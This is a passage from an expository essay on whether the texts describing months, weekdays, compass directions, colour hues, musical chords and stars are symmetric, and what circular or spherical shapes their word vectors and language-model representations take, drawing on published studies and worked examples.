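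They also trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the 10,000 word indicators into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to restore them. When that list had 1,000 numbers, the network's vectors for the months also formed a circle. In three dimensions, the months rose and fell along a third direction, as a twice-a-year wave would produce. The weekdays also showed structure beyond a flat circle, though less clearly.

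However, symmetric statistics lead to a circle only in models that benefit from storing them. A network with enough dimensions can give every word its own direction without using the correlations. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions and kept the text the same, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles with one another and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement at sizes where the months had already lost theirs.

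Circles can also form when the data contains no cyclic correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the data had no such correlations, but the network's vectors for the numbers still contained circles because it needed sines and cosines to do the addition. A circle in a language model could therefore come from the statistics of the text, from the tasks the model has learned to perform, or from both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches the pattern of words appearing together, and for the months in their data it does.

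### A ring without a direction

Like M*, the correlations that Prieto and colleagues calculated don't depend on the order of a pair, so both statistics are the same for a forward calendar and a reversed one. Storan and colleagues prove that, for any group, the kernel has the same value at an operation and at its inverse. Adding the reflections to the shifts in the test therefore leaves the invariance R squared for the months exactly the same, and the sign of the 31 degrees per month has no meaning.

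A table that recorded the order of the words would keep the direction. Suppose we count separately how strongly a month attracts the next month later in the same text and how strongly it attracts the previous month, and the (invented) values are 0.6 and 0.2. If every month behaves the same way, each row is still a shifted copy of the one above, and waves are still the eigenvectors, provided that we allow complex numbers. The eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave becomes

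λ = K(0) + K(1)e^(2πi/12) + … + K(11)e^(2πi·11/12),

where K(d) is the attraction towards the month d places later in the calendar and K(11) is the same as one step back. If all the other intervals balance, its imaginary part is (0.6 − 0.2) × sin 30° = 0.2. The sign shows which way the calendar runs. M* replaces both values with their average, 0.4, and the imaginary part vanishes.

Language models process text in order, so they can learn the direction even though M* does not contain it. A model that can name the month after June must have learned the direction from something other than the symmetric counts.

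### What makes the months uneven

The largest single disturbance is the word "May", which appears 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb. Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if the next two words were digits, the previous word was a digit, or a neighbouring word was another month. This left 3,129 occurrences, or 16.4%, and raised the mean cosine between theory and data from 0.90 to 0.96.

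Only 16.4% of mentions of "May" refer to the month. Under the earlier formula for words with several senses, this reduces an entry of 1 in M* to about 0.28, which leaves May almost unrelated to the other months.

The filter also distorts May's counts. One of its three rules keeps an occurrence because another month is next to it, which tends to raise May's association with the other months. The filter discards phrases such as "in early May", while the other eleven months keep all their occurrences. May's row in the table is therefore not measured in quite the same way as the others. The improvement from 0.90 to 0.96 shows that the verb caused most of the problem, but not that May is now like the other months.

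Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the principal components of simple embeddings. When they gave the language model Gemma 2 2B each month's name alone, May sat away from its place on the circle at every layer. When they put the names into the sentence "The month of the year is …", the distortion faded over the layers. The irregularity in the raw counts therefore comes partly from the month and the verb sharing a spelling, and a model that can separate the two recovers a more regular shape. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of simple embeddings cannot explain how the model does this.

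Holidays are a different kind of irregularity, because they belong to the months themselves. Prieto and colleagues found that the autoencoder places "Christmas" close to "December", so the presence of "December" helps the network restore "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions almost cancel out, which keeps the network from restoring "Christmas" by mistake. The table for the twelve months could still be perfectly symmetric, since it contains no holidays, but adding "Christmas" would break the symmetry unless every other month had a matching word. A holiday can also affect the months' own entries by making two months appear together more often. Writing about Christmas and New Year, for instance, mentions both December and January, and nothing comparable links April with May.

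Mixing text from the two hemispheres weakens the seasonal signal but does not break the months' symmetry under shifts, because it affects all twelve months alike. Summer falls in July in the north and in January in the south, so a mixed body of text associates "summer" with both. A six-month shift reverses a once-a-year wave and leaves a twice-a-year wave unchanged. If a share p of the text comes from the south, the yearly wave in the word's association with the months is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2p, while the half-yearly wave keeps its full size. With a tenth of the text from the south, the yearly wave loses a fifth of its strength.

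### The weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* shows that weekdays form a circle in the activations of language models, and the circle also appears in simpler models. When Prieto and colleagues repeated their experiment on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order. This is the closest published counterpart to the month tests, but it has no invariance score. Karkada and colleagues tested months, dates, years and American states, and Storan and colleagues tested months, chords and stars. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday to study a model's activations, but they did not count how often the days appear together.

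Psychological evidence suggests that the days are less equal than the months. In *Mental Representations of Weekdays* (Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins, 2015), people mistook the current day most often on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, usually for a neighbouring day. In a second study, people were slowest to name the current day in midweek and fastest on Monday and Friday. In a third, people had fewer associations with Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday than with the other days, and their associations with Monday were strongly negative. The midweek names also appeared less often in Google searches of web pages and books.

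Confusion between neighbouring days is what we would expect if similarity depends on distance around the week, and that kind of regularity produces a ring. But the sparser associations of the midweek days are evidence against a transitive symmetry, which would require Wednesday to have the same standing as Monday. Neither finding translates directly into M*. M* divides out the lower frequency of the midweek names, and the sparser associations are with words outside the set, such as "weekend" or "office", which the table for the seven days does not include.

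The weekend is more likely to show up in the table itself. "Saturday" and "Sunday" often appear together in opening hours, sports fixtures and weekend plans, while "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have no common name as a pair. In an invented example, suppose neighbouring days have an entry of 0.6, days two apart 0.4 and days three apart 0.3. This table is exactly symmetric, so its invariance R squared is 1. Doubling the entry for Saturday and Sunday to 1.2 lowers the R squared over the 21 pairs of different days to about 0.65. The months have 66 pairs, so one unusual pair would lower their R squared less. A real table for the weekdays would therefore probably score below one for the months, but this would have to be measured.

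The measurement would be easy, since weekday names are common and none has a second meaning as troublesome as that of "may". Ruling out luck as the cause of a good score would be harder. Seven words can be arranged in a circle in 360 ways, ignoring the starting point and the direction. Stepping around the circle one, two or three days at a time sorts the pairs of days into the same three classes, so only 120 arrangements can have different scores. Even if the calendar order beat all the others, a random order would do as well once in 120 times. Repeating the test in several languages would strengthen the result, though languages whose speakers share the same working week don't provide fully independent evidence.

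## Are compass directions and hues symmetric in text?

Compass directions and hues form circles with no start or end. Someone who keeps turning right eventually faces the first direction again, and a colour that moves steadily from red through yellow, green and blue returns to red. The week and the calendar, by contrast, are human designs, and the week has a point where one round ends and the next begins. We might therefore expect the words for directions and hues to be at least as symmetric in text as the months. No published study appears to have calculated M* for either set, so the evidence has to come from how people use the words and how models handle them.

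### Turning the compass

A clockwise quarter turn sends north to east, east to south, south to west and west to north, so quarter turns act on the four words as Z_4. If we add northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest, eighth turns act on the eight words as Z_8. Including the reflections gives D_4 and D_8. Both cyclic actions are free and transitive, so invariance under the turns would imply invariance under the reflections, as it does for the months.

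Quarter turns sort the six pairs of the four words into four neighbouring pairs, such as north and east, and two opposite pairs. M* must have one value for all the neighbouring pairs and one value for both opposite pairs. The eight words have 28 pairs in four classes, for directions 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees apart. They would make a much better test, because eight words can be arranged in a cycle in 1,260 ways that give different classes of pairs, and four words in only three.

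Quarter turns can also act on all eight words at once. This action is not transitive, because no quarter turn takes north to northeast, so the rarer intermediate names can have different statistics from the other four. But even this weaker symmetry conflicts with the way English forms the intermediate names, which put "north" or "south" first. If the first part of the compound matters more, "northeast" is closer to "north" than to "east". A clockwise quarter turn takes "northeast" to "southeast", "north" to "east" and "east" to "south", so the symmetry would require "southeast" to be closer to "east" than to "south", whereas the naming rule would make it closer to "south".

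Exchanging north with south preserves the naming rule, and so does exchanging east with west. These two swaps, their combination (a half turn) and the identity form Z_2 × Z_2, which is also the group of the Kariera marriage sections. The group acts differently here, because the marriage rules connect every section with every other, while these swaps never take north to east.

### Names on the map

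Place names also disturb the swaps. There is a North Korea and a South Korea but no East Korea, and the United States has a West Virginia but no East Virginia. "The West" can mean an alliance of rich democracies or the setting of a cowboy film, and "the North" and "the South" were the two sides of the American Civil War. An article on Korea or the Civil War mentions "north" and "south" often and "east" rarely, while an article on divided Germany mentions "east" often and "north" and "south" rarely. Whether north and south are more strongly associated than east and west therefore depends partly on which subjects a body of text covers.

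An invented example shows the effect on the shape. Suppose each word has an entry of 1.5 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour, 1.0 for north with south and 0.6 for east with west. The pattern that separates north from south has an eigenvalue of 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the one that separates east from west has 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Quarter-turn symmetry would make these eigenvalues equal. Because they differ, north and south sit 0.50 from the centre, while east and west sit 0.67 from it. The circle is squashed along the north-south axis because north and south appear together more often than east and west. A third pattern, which puts north and south on one side and east and west on the other, has the largest eigenvalue of the three, 1.3, so the division into two pairs of opposites would be the most prominent feature of the four vectors.

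North also has a fixed role that the other directions lack, because it is at the top of most maps and navigators measure bearings from it. A standard list adds little to the ring, because English speakers usually recite "north, south, east and west", which pairs the opposites instead of going round the circle. With the 16-word window that Storan and colleagues used for the months, one such list gives the six pairs of directions weights between 13 and 16, so it hardly distinguishes neighbours from opposites.

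Compass directions are also irregular in text because different things lie in each direction. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that, in fixed word vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to American universities and cities. These associations belong to the places and not to the words "east" and "west", but they illustrate the problem, since a rotation from east to south would have to map British spelling to something equivalent in the south.

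No published study appears to have probed the geometry of the four direction words in a language model. The closest evidence is about how well models answer questions about directions.

### Do models treat the directions alike?

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) tests models on 5,760 questions made from six templates. In a typical question, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must give the direction of the lake (west). Other templates have the walker turn around, or replace the lake with a park, a road or the sea around an island. Each template is filled in with every combination of 16 direction settings, ten ways of moving, from walking to unicycling, and six grammatical persons. Models had to choose among all eight directions, so guessing scores 12.5%.

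These questions are a good test of symmetry because rotating or reflecting every direction in a question, along with its answer, gives another question of the same kind. A model that treated the directions symmetrically would be equally accurate whichever direction was correct.

The eight models tested in 2024 did not come close to this. The best, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 59.5% of the questions correctly. It answered "north" 138 times when the answer was "south", but "south" only ten times when the answer was "north". Each direction is the correct answer to 720 questions, so these are error rates of 19% and 1.4%. A version of GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was "west" and never made the opposite mistake. Some of the other models were biased the other way, and Cohn and Blackwell had no good explanation. One possible cause is that the instructions listed north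 before south and east before west in every question. That could produce a bias towards north and east, but not the reverse.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) extended the test to 28 models. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before it answers, scored highest at 92%. Every model except GPT-4.5 did better on the four main directions than on the intermediate ones. Accuracy still differed between individual directions, sometimes oddly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 82.5% of the questions whose answer was southeast and 61.4% of those whose answer was north. Among the four main directions, o1 used the least reasoning for north and the most for east. The newest models in the study date from April 2025, and later ones may no longer make these errors.

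The errors don't look like confusion between neighbours on a ring. If models mixed up directions because their vectors were close, we would expect most wrong answers to be 45 degrees out. The most common error was 90 degrees for 11 models and 180 degrees for five. These models may be repeating a direction given in the question. In the lake example, the correct answer is west, but the question also gives the walker's heading (south), which is 90 degrees away from west, and the position of the shore (east), which is 180 degrees away.

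The benchmark is therefore evidence against quarter-turn symmetry in the models' reasoning, at least for this generation of models. It does not show whether the text or the vectors are uneven.

### Three circles of colour

"The colour circle" can refer to three things. One is the colour wheel in image-editing software, which gives each hue an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. Its designers made it symmetric, so rotating it by any angle takes each pure hue to another pure hue.

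The usual standard for perceived similarity between colours is CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. One of its three axes is lightness, from 0 to 100. Pure yellow on a computer screen has a lightness of about 97 and pure blue about 32, so a rotation that takes yellow to blue cannot preserve how colours look. The hues still form a closed loop, but the loop is tilted and uneven.

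The third circle is the colour names, which divide the wheel into unequal parts. *Perceptual Asymmetry Between Hue Categories* (Kadyrgali, Toganas and colleagues, 2026) measured these parts using the judgements of 2,496 people. It gave each hue a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, in each of nine categories, so neighbouring categories can overlap. It defined the width of a category as the range of hues with a membership of at least one half. The last column of the table, calculated from the category boundaries, gives the angle between the middles of neighbouring categories.

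| Name | Width | Overlap with the next name | Centre to next centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 32.0° | 15° | 29.8° |
| Orange | 27.5° | 12° | 21.5° |
| Yellow | 15.5° | 19° | 55.8° |
| Green | 96.0° | 47° | 62.5° |
| Cyan | 29.0° | 11° | 24.0° |
| Light blue | 19.0° | 27° | 37.3° |
| Blue | 55.5° | 30° | 50.5° |
| Violet | 45.5° | 45° | 42.8° |
| Magenta | 40.0° | 21° | 36.0° |

Green is more than six times as wide as yellow, whereas nine equal hue categories would each be 40 degrees wide. No rotation except a full turn maps the categories onto one another. Shifting every name by one place moves green by 62.5 degrees but orange by only 21.5.

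Part of this inequality comes from the choice of coordinates. Igali and Shamoi (2026) explain in *Beyond Color Geometry* that the underlying colour model uses the hue angle from HSI, a transformation of a screen's red, green and blue values. Equal steps in this angle do not produce equal changes in appearance. If the greens between 60 and 150 degrees look rather alike, we would expect people who name colours by similarity to have a wide category for green. Kadyrgali and colleagues held saturation and intensity constant, and they note that the boundaries may move under other conditions. The unequal widths rule out rotational symmetry for this particular wheel, but they are weaker evidence about perception.

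However, colour names and perceived similarity differ. Igali and Shamoi compared eleven image-processing networks with the graded human categories and with CIELAB distances for 330 standard colour chips. After they controlled for CIELAB distance, ten of the networks still correlated with the human categories, with partial correlations between 0.16 and 0.47 for images of shaded spheres.

### Colours in models that see

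Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, represent hues in a loop with some of the same unevenness. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave three of these models images of a single coloured shape in 100 hues, spaced evenly around the colour wheel. For each hue, they averaged the activations and subtracted the overall mean. The 100 resulting vectors form a closed loop in the order of the wheel, but the greens bunch tightly together.

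The vectors affect the models' answers. Using a similar set of vectors for six colours, Savietto and colleagues replaced one colour's component in the activations for a photograph with another's. In one example, a model described a red rose as blue. Across 300 replacements per model, the models gave the new colour in 85% to 96% of cases.

Savietto and colleagues also calculated the similarity between the vector for each hue h and the vector for the hue Δ degrees further on. If the vectors had rotation symmetry, the curve of similarity against Δ would be the same for every h, and that curve would be the kernel. The curves differ between hues. Their average falls until hues are about 90 degrees apart and then rises again in places. They don't report how much of the variation the average curve explains, so we cannot compare the hues with the months.

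The cause of the bunching is uncertain. Savietto and colleagues first attribute it to the words that the language part of the model uses, but later say it could come from either the language part or the visual part. They spaced the hues evenly on the software wheel, so even a model that matched human vision perfectly would show some bunching. A comparison with CIELAB distances would help separate the explanations.

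### Colour words in models that only read

Text-only models learn about colours only from what people write. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared the vectors for colour terms with the CIELAB coordinates of colour chips and found that their structures partly match. Models based on pointwise mutual information, the statistic that M* approximates, captured some of this structure, and BERT captured markedly more. Larger language models matched the CIELAB structure better than smaller ones.

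*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a text-only model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% by chance. The scoring required an exact match, so "wine" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "dark red". The result suggests the model had learned how the colours are arranged, but doesn't show whether the arrangement is even.

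The clearest loop of colour names is in Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley's *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). They put names from a large online colour survey into a standard sentence and embedded each sentence with an OpenAI text-embedding model. The first three principal components show a loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. They had first removed pale and very bright colours, names such as those of fruits and gemstones, and some outliers, so the loop describes a selected set of names.

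Modell and colleagues then asked whether distances round the loop match distances round the wheel. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours, measured the shortest path along these links between each pair, and compared its length with the difference in hue. The same comparison for the 365 dates of the year gave a correlation of 0.97, but for colours they call equal distances only "weakly plausible". In their example of the years from 1900 to 1999, the vectors lie along a curve in almost perfect order but are not evenly spaced, with recent years further apart than early ones.

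Other results are less favourable to the wheel. *Color Me Correctly* (Tsai, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) compared the distances between the text embeddings of eleven basic colour terms with the distances between the colours in six colour spaces, including CIELAB, and found only weak correlations. This is a poor test of a hue circle, though, because black, white and grey have no hue, and brown is roughly a dark orange. When Tsai and colleagues split the terms into warm, cool and neutral groups, the average correlation with CIELAB rose to 0.924, but the groups are very small. Blue, green and purple form only three pairs, and a random ordering of three distances agrees perfectly with the colour space one time in six.

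The newest study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), used descriptions of colours in up to ten languages. It compared the similarities between descriptions at each layer of a model with the CIELAB similarities of the colours described, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The scores were low, peaking in the early layers and dropping by about 80% by the last one. In five text-only models, peak scores were 0.31 to 0.41 for English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", and 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one.

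Some of the early agreement may come from shared words. For three of the five models, agreement in a controlled comparison peaked at the input, before any processing. There, the vector for a description is the average of the vectors for its parts, so "dark green" resembles "light green" because both contain "green". Loyola and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to separate warm from cool colours, with up to 96.7% accuracy. But a classifier can separate the two halves of a loop even if the hues are unevenly spaced or out of order within each half. Their measure of agreement also includes lightness and saturation, so a low score doesn't rule out a loop of hues.

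### Order without rotation

The loop that Modell and colleagues found is evidence of a cyclic order, as is Kemp and Tenenbaum's ring of colours. Shifting every name by the same number of places preserves that order even if the names are unevenly spaced, but rotation symmetry also requires equal spacing.

The invariance R squared does not separate equal steps from unequal ones very well. Suppose the association between two of the nine hue names fell linearly with the angle between their centres in the table above. Neighbouring centres are between 21.5 and 62.5 degrees apart, yet the invariance R squared under Z_9, over the 36 pairs of different names, would still be 0.89. If the association instead halved with every 30 degrees, the score would be 0.82. Both scores are close to the months' 0.87 in text8, so a similar score for colours would not show that the steps are equal. The positions of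 the individual words would be better evidence, as they were for the months.

For hue, the evidence supports a cyclic order in text-only models but counts against a rotation. A model that never saw colours learned vectors with this order, at least for well-chosen colour names. But the names cover unequal parts of the wheel, and the test for equal distances gave a weak result. A rotation of the names might still hold approximately in M*, because the table depends on how writers combine colours, not on the width of each category.

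There is less evidence for a cyclic structure among compass directions. No measurement shows that their order on a map organises the four words in text, and English usage favours dividing them into opposites. The most plausible symmetries are swapping north with south and east with west, and place names make even those approximate.

Counting words would settle much of this question, but colour names are hard to count because some have other meanings. "Orange" is also a fruit, "violet" is a flower and a first name, and "green" refers to a political movement. Even a clean count of the six basic hues would give weaker evidence than a count of the weekdays, because six words have only 60 distinguishable arrangements, while seven have 120.

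## Are musical pitches, chords and the stars symmetric in the texts that describe them?

Unlike the colour names, the twelve notes of the modern Western scale are evenly spaced by design. A singer who finds a song too high can lower every note by the same amount, and listeners will still recognise the song. The stars are scattered unevenly, but the sphere on which we see them has no edge and no special point. Storan and colleagues tested whether these symmetries carry over into written chord sequences and books about the night sky. The evidence is strong for chords, but for stars it depends on the kind of book.

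### Twelve notes and 24 chords

Doubling the frequency of a sound raises it by an octave, which Western music divides into twelve equal steps, or semitones. Notes an octave apart share a name, and a pitch class is the set of all notes with one name, such as every C on a piano. Numbered from 0 for C to 11 for B, the pitch classes form a cycle of twelve. Transposition by n semitones adds n to every pitch class. Inversion subtracts every pitch class from a fixed number, which turns rising steps into falling ones. In both cases, we add or subtract 12 if the result falls outside the range from 0 to 11.

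A major triad is a chord made of a root note and the notes four and seven semitones above it, so C major is 0, 4 and 7. A minor triad uses the notes three and seven semitones above its root, so C minor is 0, 3 and 7. Twelve roots and two types give 24 triads. Transposition moves the root and keeps the type, while inversion changes the type. For example, subtracting the notes of C major from 0 gives 0, 8 and 5, which is F minor. For any two triads, exactly one of the twelve transpositions and twelve inversions takes the first to the second, so the action is free and transitive and the theorem for finite groups applies.

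The order of the operations matters. If we transpose C major up four semitones, we get E major, and inverting that by subtracting its notes from 0 gives C sharp minor. If we invert C major first, we get F minor, and moving that up four semitones gives A minor. The 24 operations form the dihedral group D_12.

*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) describes another action of D_12 on the triads, generated by three operations. P exchanges C major with C minor, R exchanges C major with A minor, and L exchanges C major with E minor. Each operation changes one note of the chord and keeps the other two. *Non-Commutative Homometry in the Dihedral Groups* (2017) explains that if we label each triad with a group element, transposition and inversion multiply the label on the left, and P, L and R multiply it on the right.

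The two actions constrain M* differently. Doing L and then R moves every major chord up seven semitones and every minor chord down seven. Doing this three times takes C major to A major and A minor to C minor. If M* were invariant under this move, its entry for C major and A minor, which share two notes, would equal its entry for A major and C minor, which share none.

### Bach's chorales

Storan and colleagues converted 371 Bach chorales (four-part hymn settings) into sequences of chords, ignoring octaves and the order of notes within a chord. This gave 24,374 chords of 92 types, and the 24 triads made up 78% of the chords. The researchers calculated M* for the triads, treating each chord as a word and counting pairs up to three chords apart.

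The table has 300 free values without symmetry. Transposition symmetry reduces them to 26, with seven for pairs of major chords (one for each interval from zero to six semitones), seven for pairs of minor chords, and twelve for mixed pairs. Inversion adds only the requirement that two minor chords have the same entry as two major chords the same interval apart. Mixed pairs already satisfy inversion symmetry, so this removes seven values and leaves 19. The invariance R squared was 0.830 for transposition alone and 0.822 with inversion added.

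The small loss shows that major chords and minor chords combine among themselves in nearly the same pattern. It is weaker evidence that Bach's music would still make sense if inverted. Inversion mainly reverses the direction of every step, and M* hides this because it ignores which chord comes first. In a table that kept the order, inversion symmetry would require minor chords to tend to move up by seven semitones if major chords tended to move down by seven. That would probably be much harder to satisfy.

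The R squared includes the 24 entries that pair a chord with itself, which may raise it. But random relabelling keeps those entries on the diagonal, so any increase also applies to the shuffled tables. None of 2,000 relabellings came close to 0.822. Storan and colleagues also scored several rival symmetries.

| Entries that must be equal | Free values | R squared |
|---|---|---|
| None (the raw table) | 300 | 1 |
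| Pairs related by transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Pairs related by transposition or inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| Pairs equally far apart on one ring of 24 alternating major and minor chords | 13 | 0.699 |
| Pairs related by transposition, after merging each major chord with its relative minor (C major with A minor) | 7 | 0.632 |
| Pairs related by P, L and R | 19 | 0.442 |
| Pairs related by separate transpositions of major and minor chords | 15 | 0.440 |
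| Pairs related by transposition or inversion, with two values for all mixed pairs | 9 | 0.435 |

The comparison with P, L and R is the most useful because it changes only the action and keeps the same group and number of free values. The last two rows give all the mixed pairs one or two values, which loses almost half of what the transposition model captures, so much of the structure lies in those pairs.

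The symmetric model also needs less data. On unseen chorales, it predicted chord positions with a cosine of 0.892 after training on 12 chorales, while the raw table needed about 50 to do as well. When trained on half of the collection, the raw table did slightly better than every symmetric model, which suggests that Bach's harmony departs a little from the symmetry in consistent ways.

### Why the circle is one of fifths

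A fifth is a step of seven semitones, such as from C to G. Going up by fifths from C reaches all twelve notes before returning to C, and musicians call this order the circle of fifths. The scales of neighbouring keys on this circle differ by one note, so pieces tend to combine chords that lie close together on it.

For the chords, the theorem predicts up to five kinds of plane, one for each two-dimensional irrep of D_12. In each plane, the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same radius. In a plane of kind h, moving up one semitone turns a major chord by 30h degrees. The largest plane in Bach's data has h = 5, which is 150 degrees per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords of the same type a fifth apart are neighbours on their circle.

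The measured positions match this prediction with a mean cosine of 0.98, against 0.40 for shuffled labels. The match falls to 0.94 in the second plane and 0.80 in the third. The symmetry alone does not determine whether the ring runs in semitones or in fifths, just as it does not determine whether the ring of months runs in calendar order or in five-month steps. The order depends on the kernel, and so on which chords Bach put near each other.

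For a more independent check, Storan and colleagues tested ChordBERT, a small network with 4.71 million parameters that learns to fill in missing chords. They averaged its activations for each triad and found the same two circles, with a cosine of 0.91 against 0.29 for shuffled labels. They chose the third layer because its main components matched the predicted irrep especially well, so the 0.91 comes from a favourable layer, not a typical one.

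### Music as written and music in every key

Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, compared models trained with and without exact transposition symmetry in the data. They used chords from the first movements of Beethoven's 32 piano sonatas and from the Beatles' songs, and reduced them to the 24 triads. They trained one set of word2vec models on the music as written and another on all twelve transpositions of every sequence. The models trained on the original music made more passes through it, so that both sets had about the same amount of training.

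To test the symmetry, they transposed every chord and compared the arrangement of the vectors before and after. The mismatch is the difference left after the best alignment, and it is 0 for a perfect fit. The neighbour overlap compares each chord's eight nearest neighbours before and after transposition, and it is 1 for identical sets and about 0.2 for random ones.

| Music | Training data | Mismatch | Neighbour overlap |
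|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | As written | 0.464 | 0.609 |
| Beethoven | All twelve keys | 0.074 | 0.875 |
| Beatles | As written | 0.622 | 0.480 |
| Beatles | All twelve keys | 0.180 | 0.792 |

The transposed data also gave a more regular circle of fifths, especially for minor chords. As Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues point out, the consistency of the models trained on transposed data is partly built into that data. The models trained on the written music are more informative. They kept far more neighbours from key to key than expected by chance, but their overall arrangement changed considerably, so the symmetry in real music is approximate.

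We can't tell from this comparison how much of the irregularity comes from the composers. Training on exactly symmetric data still left some mismatch, so training adds error. The collections are also small, with 9,542 and 13,470 chords, and pooling twelve copies of each sequence reduces noise as well as enforcing symmetry.

Still, composers' preferences for certain keys can alone break the symmetry. Suppose, as an invented example, that every song uses three chords equally often: the major chord on the first note of its key, and those five and seven semitones above it. If all twelve keys are equally common, every pair of major chords a fifth apart, such as C major and G major, has an entry of 0.91 in M*. If instead the keys of C, G, D and F account for 20% of songs each, and the other eight for 2.5% each, C major and G major appear in so many songs that they would often occur together by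 chance, and their entry falls to 0.11. The entry for F sharp major and C sharp major, which are rare but usually appear together, rises to 1.60. The entries now differ, although every song still follows the same pattern relative to its key.

### Notes and chords in prose

The result for Bach supports the theory, because a symmetry in the data led to the predicted shape, but it is little evidence about English. Every token in a chord sequence stands for a chord that a composer placed next to others. In prose, "A" is usually an article, "C" can be a vitamin or a programming language, and C sharp and D flat name the same pitch class. No published study appears to have calculated M* for note names in ordinary text.

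Even vectors trained on musical notation don't always form a circle. *From melodic note sequences to pitches using word2vec* (Defays, 2024) treats the notes of melodies as words and gives each note a vector of only two numbers. A weighted sum of the two numbers predicted a note's pitch with a correlation of up to 0.86 for 20 French children's songs and up to 0.79 for part of a Bach violin sonata. When Defays shuffled the notes across all the songs, the correlation fell below 0.3, but it stayed near 0.78 when he shuffled them only within each song. Much of the pattern therefore comes from which notes occur in the same song. He gave notes in different octaves different names, so his vocabulary ran from a lowest note to a highest, and the vectors mainly recovered that line.

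The best-known result about pitch in language models uses frequencies instead of note names. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of tones, giving each tone's frequency in hertz and three human ratings as examples. The 25 tones covered two octaves in semitone steps. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92, about the same as the correlation between two halves of the human ratings (0.90). Rated similarity fell as the tones moved apart but rose sharply at exactly twelve semitones.

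Marjieh and colleagues also obtained a helix from GPT-3's ratings, in which the tones rise in pitch and complete one turn per octave. But before plotting it, they replaced each pair's rating with the average for all pairs the same interval apart. This averaging imposes transposition symmetry on the ratings, so the helix cannot be evidence for that symmetry. It does show that octaves stand out on average. A model could have learned this from explicit statements that an octave doubles the frequency, and GPT-4 did refer to octaves and ratios when explaining its answers. The result does not depend on how often note names appear together.

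The evidence is clearer in networks that process sound, because researchers can transpose their input. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, shifted recordings one semitone at a time and searched two music models for features that replaced one another in step with the shifts. They found closed rings of twelve features for major chords and for minor chords, and another ring that follows the key of the piece. Their method assumes transposition, so it can find such rings but cannot measure how much of the models' activity the rings account for.

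A recording shifted in pitch is still music, but shifting the note names in prose about music usually makes the prose inaccurate. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is in C minor, so a sentence that puts it in C sharp minor is false. Writers mostly mention keys in connection with particular works, instruments and performers, which stay the same when the names are shifted. We should therefore expect note names in prose to be less symmetric than chords in a score.

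### Waves on a sphere

From Earth, the stars appear to lie on the inside of a sphere. Rotations act transitively on the sphere because they can carry any point to any other, but they do not act freely, because turning the sky around the axis through Sirius leaves Sirius where it is. They also do not act on the names of the stars, since a rotation by ten degrees would probably carry Sirius to a spot with no named star, whereas a shift of the calendar always takes a month to a month. The sphere theorem of Storan and colleagues treats the names as samples from all points of the sphere and requires that M* depend only on the angle between two objects.

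Under this condition, the patterns that make up the word vectors are spherical harmonics, which are waves that fit on a sphere. They come in sets, with three patterns of degree 1, five of degree 2, seven of degree 3 and so on. The degree-1 patterns are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere. Higher degrees vary more rapidly, and one of the degree-2 patterns, for instance, separates both poles from the equator. All patterns of degree ℓ share the eigenvalue

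c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

Here t is the cosine of the angle between two objects, C is the kernel, and P_ℓ is a fixed polynomial, with P_1(t) = t and P_2(t) = (3t² − 1)/2.

If the kernel is C(t) = t, two names for the same spot have an entry of 1, names of objects at right angles have 0, and names of opposite objects have −1. Then c_1 is 1/3 and all the other eigenvalues are 0. Each name's three coordinates give its exact position in the sky, so the vectors form a sphere. Adding ½t² to the kernel associates close neighbours more strongly and makes opposite objects less strongly opposed. This leaves c_1 unchanged and makes c_2 equal to 1/15, so the names spread into five further dimensions, where their coordinates are a little under half as large. A sphere is therefore the simplest case, and we should expect other dimensions whenever nearby objects are more strongly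 associated than a linear kernel allows.

### The sky in large language models

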